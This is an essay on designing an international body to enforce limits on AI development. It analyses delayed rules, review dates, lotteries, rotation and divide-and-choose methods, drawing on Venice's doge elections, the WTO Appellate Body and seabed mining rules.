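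Delaying a rule does not make negotiators more impartial if they already know how they will rank when it takes effect. The European Union's Lisbon Treaty, signed in 2007, gave the more populous countries greater weight in Council votes, but only from November 2014. Germany could be sure in 2007 that it would still have the largest population seven years later. The delay therefore probably made nobody more impartial, though it helped to win over Poland, which stood to lose influence.

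If an enforcer's rules take effect only after a delay, dangerous AI could arrive in the meantime. If each year without limits carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, waiting three years carries a risk of almost 6%. That would be a lot of risk to accept for fairer inspections. Vermeule quotes Jon Elster, a political theorist, who called delaying a whole constitution "utopian and probably undesirable", because people tend to write constitutions in a crisis, when they need them to take effect quickly.

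Delay also means governing with old information. Vermeule imagines a rule that postpones all legislation for ten years, so that the laws in force were always written by legislators who knew nothing of the past decade. Even a three-year delay would be long for technical rules about AI. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a limit on training computation that took effect three years after it was written would allow models that would have needed 27 times as much computation when it was written.

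The founders could avoid most of this by delaying only some clauses. Basic inspections and limits on training could start at once, while permanent voting shares and the right to appoint inspectors would take effect several years later. But somebody would have to vote and appoint inspectors in the meantime, and the founders would know whom the interim rules favoured.

Interim rules can also last. Under Article 106 of the UN Charter, the five great powers may act jointly to keep the peace until special agreements with member states give the Security Council enough troops. No state has concluded such an agreement, so the condition for ending the arrangement has never been met. To avoid a similar result, the enforcer's interim rules would need a fixed end date, and the permanent rules would then have to take effect automatically.

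Vermeule identifies another drawback, which the American framers would have called a loss of energy. People who can't tell whether a decision will benefit them have less reason to make one. He uses this to explain why the Constitution puts more such constraints on Congress, which the framers thought too active, than on the president, whom they wanted to be vigorous. An enforcer could likewise require a waiting period for changes to voting rights but not for an inspector who finds an illegal training run. The same loss of energy could affect the founding, since a government that expects no special advantage from an enforcer may not bother to lead the negotiations.

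Delegates' personal ambitions are easier to deal with than their countries' interests. The French assembly that wrote the constitution of 1791 barred its own members from the first legislature under it, so they could not benefit from giving that legislature too much power. Vermeule classes this as a conflict-of-interest rule, because it made members certain that they would not benefit. Barring delegates from working for the enforcer for its first few years would have little downside, although it would exclude some of the people who understood the rules best.

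### Review dates and amendments

Nobody knows enough about AI to write rules that will still make sense in thirty years. A review date limits the damage from mistakes, but it also shortens the period the leader has to worry about. A leader with q = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 prefers the neutral rule if the founders' choice is permanent. If the founders will choose again later, it prefers the neutral rule only if the period before that choice is at least 15 years. Finke recommends five to seven years, which is much too short to make this leader prefer the neutral rule.

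Finke has good reasons for a short period, since he wants the limits to end when they are no longer needed. He also recognises that a fixed end date creates problems. Developers who expect no renewal can spend the last years preparing for a burst of training, and anyone who wants to influence the renewal knows when to apply pressure. The original strategic arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a 15-year term and allowed five-year extensions. Its eventual successor, New START, had a ten-year term and allowed extensions of up to five years. The parties extended it shortly before it ran out, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

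Terms that expire sooner give founders less to haggle over. In the example with 1% interest, if the terms lapsed after five years, winning the argument about votes would be worth about 10 instead of 200, and the average standoff would fall from 25 years to about 15 months. But the founders would face another standoff each time the terms ran out, with no agreement in force until it ended.

The outcome of a review depends heavily on what happens if the members can't agree. If a privilege continues until everybody votes to remove it, its holder can wait for the review to end. But if the privilege lapses unless the others renew it, the holder has to persuade them, which the UN's permanent members have never needed to do.

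The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its less favoured members something closer to a real opportunity, a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for a further fixed period. In 1995, the parties chose to continue it indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons gained a stronger review process and new promises on disarmament, but they gave up the threat of a shorter extension. Many of them probably thought this was worthwhile, because they also benefited from keeping their neighbours from getting the bomb.

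Founders of an enforcer could give different clauses different lifetimes. General rules about votes and appeals could be long-lasting and hard to amend, so that a leading state would have to consider living under them if it fell behind. A privilege for a named state could lapse after ten years unless a large majority renewed it, so states would have less reason to fight for it. Technical limits could be easier to change. The Montreal Protocol works partly this way. A vote to tighten controls on chemicals already covered binds every member, but an amendment to add new chemicals binds only the states that ratify it.

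A technical limit can also be a partisan rule, like a training ceiling that stops only one state's project. A leading state would fear that its rivals would use limits against it if they were easy to change, but making them hard to change might leave the enforcer too slow to react to a dangerous discovery. It seems a reasonable compromise to let emergency limits start immediately but expire after a few months unless a larger majority confirms them, though a hostile majority could still use those months to hurt a rival.

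### How long is a long time in AI?

A rule's length in years matters less than how many times the founders could change places while it lasts. If a laboratory keeps its lead from one quarter to the next with probability 0.9, its chance of leading a year from now is about 70%. With δ = 0.9, it prefers a permanent neutral rule even if the rule takes effect immediately. Such turnover is plausible among the leading companies, since the best model has sometimes come from a different company within months.

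A country that keeps its lead with probability 0.95 each year would need a ten-year delay to prefer the neutral rule. A decade without the permanent voting rules, or under interim ones, could easily cover the period when the enforcer matters most. A short delay might therefore give the founders useful uncertainty when the rules affect companies, but hardly any when they affect states.

Fast progress can also shorten a founder's horizon by making the rules irrelevant. Boudreaux and Pritchard mention a monopoly on buggy whips, which would have been very valuable in 1890 and almost worthless in 1990. A privilege based on chips could lose its value much sooner if AI came to need very few of them. If there is a 20% chance each year that the rule stops mattering, a founder with δ = 0.9 should act as if its δ were 0.72. The laboratory that keeps its lead for a year with probability 0.7 would then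 want the biased rule after all. Rapid change makes the laboratory's lead less secure, but it also gives the laboratory less reason to care about the distant years when it might be behind.

The model also assumes that the founders keep changing places forever. Many people expect advanced AI to end that by giving whoever leads at the time an advantage that nobody can overcome. Suppose a leader with q = 0.7 and δ = 0.9 thinks there is a 5% chance each year that the ranking freezes for good, with the rule still in force. That chance is enough to make the leader prefer the biased rule, because it is more likely to be ahead when the ranking freezes than it would be after many changes of place. A delay would protect the follower only if the ranking could still change when the delay ended.

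## Lotteries, rotation and dividing before choosing

The founders of an enforcer may not have the years it takes for positions to change. A lottery can make people uncertain about their positions in an afternoon, but Brennan and Buchanan doubted that people would accept just any lottery. In their example, a randomly chosen citizen may imprison anybody. Everyone has the same chance of becoming the dictator, but each person could lose far more under somebody else's arbitrary rule than he could expect to gain from his own.

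People don't have to dislike risk to think this way. Brennan and Buchanan argue that officials who behave worse than average do more harm than the better ones do good, and they illustrate this with monopolies. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price, while the other half charge the competitive price out of public spirit. The loss to society grows with the square of a monopolist's cut in output, so the average loss is twice what it would be if every monopolist cut output by the average amount.

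The same reasoning applies if founders draw the enforcer's director by lot. Suppose each candidate's abuse of the office would rate between 0 and 10, and the harm is the square of that rating. If half the candidates would rate 10 and half 0, the expected harm is 50, while a director rated 5 would do only 25. If the charter limits the director's powers so that nobody can exceed 4, the expected harm falls to 8. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a lottery over control seems acceptable only if the founders first limit what the winner can do.

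### What each device hides

Founders could use chance, or something close to it, in four ways.

| Device | What it hides | From whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders draw their roles after writing the rules | Which role each founder will have | All the founders | The draw |
| A lottery picks the drafters | Who will write the rules | Governments and lobbyists | The draw, before drafting starts |
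| A lottery or rotation fills the enforcer's offices | Who will hold an office | The founders, and anyone the enforcer inspects | Each new draw (a published rotation hides nothing) |
| One founder divides and another chooses | Which share the divider will get | The divider only | The choice, perhaps days later |

The first US senators drew lots for the length of their terms in 1789. The Constitution required them to divide into three classes, whose terms would end after two, four and six years, so that a third of the seats would come up for election every two years. The Senate first assigned its members to classes, and then one senator from each class drew a slip of paper to determine its term. No senator had a selfish reason to rig the classes, because none knew which would get the longest term. The stakes were also fairly low, since a senator with a short term could seek another.

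Founders of an enforcer could draw lots for the first chair of the council, the site of the headquarters or the order in which countries receive inspectors, but not for their companies, chips or armies. If the American delegation drew the role of a small member with no data centres, the United States would still have many of them.

### When a strong founder refuses to draw

Suppose two founders can share a total of 100 if they agree. Without an agreement, the stronger could get 60 and the weaker could get 20. If they toss a coin for two roles, the stronger founder's expected share is 50, whether the roles are worth 100 and 0 or 55 and 45. If it is risk-neutral, it will refuse, even though an agreement would give the two founders 20 more in total.

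They could weight the draw instead. Both would accept a draw for the whole 100 in which the stronger founder has between a 60% and an 80% chance of winning. But weighted odds preserve the inequality that the draw was supposed to hide, and they give the stronger founder less reason to care how the rules treat the loser. If the stronger founder dislikes risk, it will demand more than a 60% chance, because a sure 60 is worth more to it than a 60% chance of 100.

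The loser may also leave the agreement. If the founders agree to give the stronger one a 70% chance of getting everything, whoever loses gets 0 and would do better by leaving. It would be safer to give the stronger founder 60 and the weaker one 20 outright, and to toss a coin for the remaining 20. On average they would still get 70 and 30, but neither could end up with less than it would get outside the agreement. They don't need the coin if they can split the 20 equally, so a draw is more useful for things they can't split, such as the headquarters.

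### Drafters with no seats to defend

Politicians who write electoral rules usually know which rules would keep them in office. In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia gave the job to 160 citizens instead. Nearly all were picked by lot, one man and one woman from each electoral district. They studied voting systems for several months, held public hearings and recommended a new system. In the 2005 referendum, about 58% of voters supported it, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed.

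The citizens had no seats to lose, and their competence doesn't seem to have been a serious problem, because they had time and expert help. But other people chose their topic and set the threshold for adopting their proposal. Drafters of a treaty would have even less control over whether it was adopted, since each government would know its own position when it decided whether to ratify.

It would also be hard to agree on whom to include in the draw. A random draw of 100 drafters from the world's population would include about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. If each government instead nominated 20 people and a lottery picked two of them, no government would know which of its nominees would write the rules, but it could nominate 20 loyal officials.

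### Keeping bad reasons out

Peter Stone, a political theorist, argues that a lottery is useful when people might otherwise choose for bad reasons. A committee that appoints an inspector may consider her competence, but also her nationality and what somebody has promised in return for the appointment. A lottery excludes all these reasons, good and bad, so it makes most sense when the candidates are about equally suitable, or when nobody trusts the committee to stick to the good reasons.

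According to *A theory of sortition, part 1 of 2* (2013), a critical essay on a blog about choosing officials by lot, Stone agrees with the political theorist Oliver Dowlen that the main purpose of this method is to stop anyone from controlling the selection. The essay calls this an "exceedingly narrow function", but it would be valuable for an enforcer, because control over appointments is among the privileges that founders would fight over hardest.

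A lottery might also produce officials who care less about power. Brennan and Buchanan expect powerful offices to go to the people who value power most, much as a monopoly licence goes to the highest bidder. A lottery gives these people no better chance than anyone else in the pool, but if the pool consists of volunteers, they will probably be the most eager to join it.

Despite these advantages, governments rarely use lotteries for important decisions. Vermeule mentions juries, panels of appeal judges and some radio licences as exceptions. To explain why the US Constitution makes so little use of lotteries, he cites Jon Elster's suggestion that people dislike admitting that reason can't settle a question, and so prefer "the rituals of reason". For the same reason, a minister may find it hard to tell her parliament that a lottery decided who would inspect the country's laboratories.

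### How Venice elected its doge

From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, Venice chose its doge, who held the highest office for life, through ten rounds of lotteries and elections (Molinari 2018, *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*). The Venetians first drew lots to pick 30 members of the Great Council, an assembly of noblemen, and cut them to nine by a second draw. The nine elected 40 people, each of whom needed seven votes. A draw reduced the 40 to 12, who elected 25 with at least nine votes each. Another draw reduced the 25 to nine, who elected 45, each of whom again needed seven votes. A last draw reduced the 45 to 11, who elected 41 with at least nine votes each. These 41 then elected the doge, who needed 25 votes.

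No family could have more than one member on a committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. Molinari writes in the published version of her paper (2020) that the procedure seems designed to stop a family or clique from installing its own candidate and taking permanent control. Anyone trying to buy the election would not have known whom to bribe until very late.

Molinari simplifies the procedure to a single draw followed by a vote, with two factions that each support one candidate. She assumes that if neither candidate gets enough votes, the electors negotiate, and each faction's chance of success equals its share of the electors. The table applies her model to a large assembly. The figures for three electors are calculated from the model and do not appear in her paper.

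| Minority's share of the assembly | Its chance if everyone votes and a simple majority wins | Its chance if everyone votes and the winner needs 80% | Its chance if three electors drawn by lot decide by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 25% | 0% | 25% | 16% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 35% |

A small minority therefore has some chance of winning under a lottery and none under a supermajority rule, but a larger minority does better under the supermajority rule. The lottery also makes bribery less rewarding. Under the 80% rule, a faction that uses bribes to grow from 19% of the assembly to 21% goes from no chance of winning to a 21% chance. With three electors drawn by lot, its chance would rise only from about 9% to 11%.

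In every version Molinari studies, the minority's chance of winning is at most its share of the assembly. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, find that the actual procedure gave minorities some opportunities, kept popular candidates more likely to win, and offered some resistance to corruption. An occasional minority victory could be less welcome in an enforcer. If a quarter of the members want to abandon the limits on AI, the others may not want a one-in-six chance that this quarter chooses the director.

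Molinari thinks the procedure may have contributed to Venice's long political stability. Other things probably helped, and we can't tell from one city how much was due to the lottery. The Venetians also gave the winner little power to abuse. Each new doge swore an oath listing what he could not do, and after his death officials could fine his heirs if he had broken it. This fits Brennan and Buchanan's warning about the random dictator.

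From 1297, membership of the Great Council was largely restricted to families that already belonged, so the draw protected noble families from one another but did nothing for everyone else in Venice. A lottery among the nationals of an enforcer's founders would have the same limitation.

### How often a bloc gets lucky

Suppose the enforcer draws 15 officials from a large pool, and a bloc of people who always vote together makes up a share p of that pool. The chance that exactly k of the 15 belong to the bloc is C(15, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(15−k), where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 15. Adding this up from k = 8 to k = 15 gives the bloc's chance of a majority. If decisions require ten votes, the bloc needs ten seats to control them but only six to block them.

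| Bloc's share of the pool | At least 8 of 15 seats | At least 10 of 15 seats | At least 6 of 15 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 6% |
| 30% | 5% | 0.4% | 28% |
| 40% | 21% | 3% | 60% |

Requiring ten votes makes it much harder for a bloc to take over, but a bloc with 40% of the pool could then usually stop the enforcer from acting. Founders who mainly fear a biased enforcer might accept this, while those who mainly fear AI would probably prefer a majority of eight.

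Repeated draws give a bloc more chances to win a majority. If the enforcer replaces all 15 officials every year for 20 years, a bloc with 20% of the pool has about an 8% chance of a majority in at least one year, and a bloc with 40% is almost certain to get one. Longer terms would mean fewer draws, but a lucky bloc would stay in control for longer. A larger board helps more: with 45 officials instead of 15, the 40% bloc's chance of a majority in any one draw falls from 21% to about 9%.

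The founders could also limit how many officials may come from one country, much as Venice limited how many could come from one family, but several allied countries could still act together. A limit for each alliance would prevent this, but the founders would have to write today's alliances into the charter, and these may change.

All these odds depend on who gets into the pool. Inspectors of AI developers need technical knowledge, so the enforcer might admit only people who pass an examination. That would address most of the worry about competence, but whoever writes the examination could tilt the pool. If it required experience at a company that trains the largest models, perhaps 60% of those who passed would be American. An American bloc would then have a 79% chance of a majority on the board of 15, even if the draw were fair. Founders who want to influence appointments would therefore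 lobby over the entry requirements, where fewer people would notice.

### Taking turns

Rotation avoids a lucky majority by giving everyone a turn. It works well between two founders. If they take the chair in alternate years, and each values next year at 0.9 of this year, the one that goes first gets only about 11% more than the other. With 50 founders, one-year terms and the same discount rate, the last founder would wait 49 years and value its turn at less than 1% of the first founder's. It might also expect the important decisions about AI to have been made by then. Founders would fight about the order, so they could draw lots for it or make the terms much shorter.

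A published order creates another problem when officials judge disputes, because a government can wait to bring a case until a friendly judge's turn comes. The World Trade Organization (WTO) tried to prevent this in its appeals court, the Appellate Body, which had seven members when full. Under its *Working Procedures for Appellate Review* (2005), three members hear each appeal. They serve in rotation, but the way they are chosen must also take account of randomness, unpredictability and every member's opportunity to serve "regardless of their national origin".

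Seven members can form 35 groups of three. If two of the seven favour a particular government, both will sit, and so form a majority, in one case out of seven. If three favour it, at least two of them will sit in 37% of cases. The three who sit must also exchange views with the other four before they finish their report, which may make it harder for a biased group to depart from the others' views.

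A government that nominates a judge or inspector does not know which assignments she will draw, but it can still nominate someone who will favour it every time. Judges also know their own nationality, and a judge may hear her own country's case. An enforcer might likewise draw an American inspector to visit a Chinese laboratory. Excluding nationals of the country involved would remove the clearest conflicts, but that country's allies and rivals would remain in the draw.

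### The court that ran out of judges

WTO members appoint the Appellate Body's judges by consensus, so a single objection can block an appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. It complained, among other things, that the judges reviewed facts they should not have and kept working on cases after their terms had ended, although the procedures allowed a former member to finish a case with the Appellate Body's permission. In 2018 it blocked a proposal by some 67 members to start filling three vacancies, according to Third World Network.

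As judges' terms ended, the lottery gradually stopped working. Four judges can form only four groups of three. From October 2018 only three judges were left, so every new appeal went to the same three. Two of their terms ended in December 2019, which left too few judges to hear new appeals. A government that lost a case could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing. The Biden administration kept the block in place, as Wikipedia's *Appellate Body* notes.

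Random selection can still work if both sides agree on the pool. In 2022, the European Union and Turkey needed arbitrators for an appeal in a dispute about medicines. According to *Arbitrators Selected in DSU Article 25 Arbitration Appeal* (2022), the parties jointly prepared a list of candidates, and three arbitrators were drawn from it at random, including a former member of the Appellate Body. The parties did not need any other government's consent.

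Founders of an enforcer could guard against a similar blockade with a rule that if members fail to fill a vacancy within six months, the enforcer will draw someone by lot from a list of qualified candidates. The rule seems worth including, but it would take away a government's main means of protest when it thinks the judges have exceeded their powers. A powerful founder might refuse to sign without some other way to correct the judges.

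### Proving that the draw was fair

A lottery can be unfair even if nobody cheats. In 1969 the United States drew birthdays on live television to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for the war in Vietnam. Officials had put the capsules into a box month by month and did not mix them well enough. Men born in December got much lower numbers on average than men born in January, so they were more likely to be drafted. People watching the draw could not tell how well officials had mixed the capsules beforehand.

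The Venetians seem to have worried about this too. Molinari reports that historians usually explain the two draws at the start of the doge's election as a practical way to make the choice from such a large council genuinely random.

Rival founders could draw lots by a method that requires each of them to trust only itself. Suppose the pool has 100 candidates, numbered from 0 to 99. Each founder picks a number from that range and seals it in an envelope. The founders open all the envelopes and add up the numbers, and the last two digits of the sum give the winner. If even one founder picked its number at random and kept it secret, every candidate has an equal chance, whatever the other founders picked.

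The weakness of this method is that the last founder to open its envelope can work out the result before anyone else, and might claim to have lost its number if it dislikes the winner. If founders used this method to draw the whole board of 15 and one of them could force a single redraw, its 40% bloc's chance of winning a majority would rise from 21% to 38%. To guard against this, the founders could require each founder to deposit a copy of its number with a third party, who would open it if that founder refused to open its own.

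### One side divides and the other chooses

Two children can share a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other picks a piece. The child who cuts doesn't know which piece she will get, so she has a selfish reason to cut evenly. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea uses a version of this method for mining the international seabed, which holds metal-rich lumps called nodules.

The rule appears in Annex III of the convention, reprinted in the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025). A company or state that wants to mine must apply for an area large and valuable enough for two mining operations. The applicant divides the area into two parts of equal estimated value and gives the Authority all its data on both. Within 45 days, or 90 if an expert has to check that the data are complete, the Authority picks the part it will reserve. Only the Enterprise, the Authority's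 mining arm, or developing countries may then work there.

The duty to hand over all the data is essential because the applicant usually knows the area better than the Authority does. Suppose its surveys show that the western half is worth 60 and the eastern half 40. If it submits everything, the Authority will take the west and leave it with 40, so it does better to move the line until each half is worth 50. If it hides the surveys and both halves look the same, it gets 50 on average, which is no better than an equal split. But if it can make the eastern half look slightly richer, the Authority will take that half and leave the applicant with 60.

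Besides relying on the applicant's self-interest, the Authority has a commission of experts check that the two parts have equal value and recommend which one to reserve (International Seabed Authority, 2024). Equal value is hard to check because some early surveys took samples 10 to 15 kilometres apart and others up to 100 kilometres apart.

The Authority relaxed the rule for two other kinds of deposit, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, because applicants had trouble finding two sites of equal value. Applicants may now offer a future stake in a joint venture with the Enterprise instead. Every applicant for sulphides has done so, as have three of the four contractors for crusts. This suggests that dividing works less well when nobody can value the pieces, though applicants may simply have wanted to avoid the cost of surveying a second site.

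For nodules, the rule has largely worked as intended. By 2024, contractors sponsored by seven developing countries had received about 502,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed. But a fair division does not determine who later benefits from the reserved part. China has contributed reserved areas as an applicant and, as a developing country, also sponsors a company that received one. A Canadian company owns the contractors sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. A miner that gives up an area also has the first right to join the Enterprise in working it. If the Enterprise has not applied for the area after at least 15 years, the miner can apply for it, as long as it offers the Enterprise a partnership. An applicant may therefore hope to profit from both halves, so it has less reason to care which one the Authority picks.

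An enforcer could use the same idea for monitoring equipment, which neither the inspectors nor the country under inspection would want the other to build. Suppose the host country supplies ten identical chip-monitoring devices, and the inspectors choose five at random to take apart and install the other five. If the host has tampered with all ten, the inspectors will find out, provided they can recognise tampering. If it has tampered with two, they have a 78% chance of taking apart at least one of them. The host could not know in advance which devices the inspectors would take apart, and it would lose a great deal of trust if they caught it.

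The method could also help two founders share out offices. One might put control of inspections and the secretariat on one list and exemptions and appeals on another, then let the other founder choose. This works best if both value the offices similarly. If the divider knows that its rival cares most about exemptions, it can put that office on a list with little else and expect to keep the rest. A founder that could get 60% of the total by staying out would still refuse an equal division. If the United States and China shared out every office this way, each might be satisfied with its list, but the other countries under the enforcer's authority would have none.
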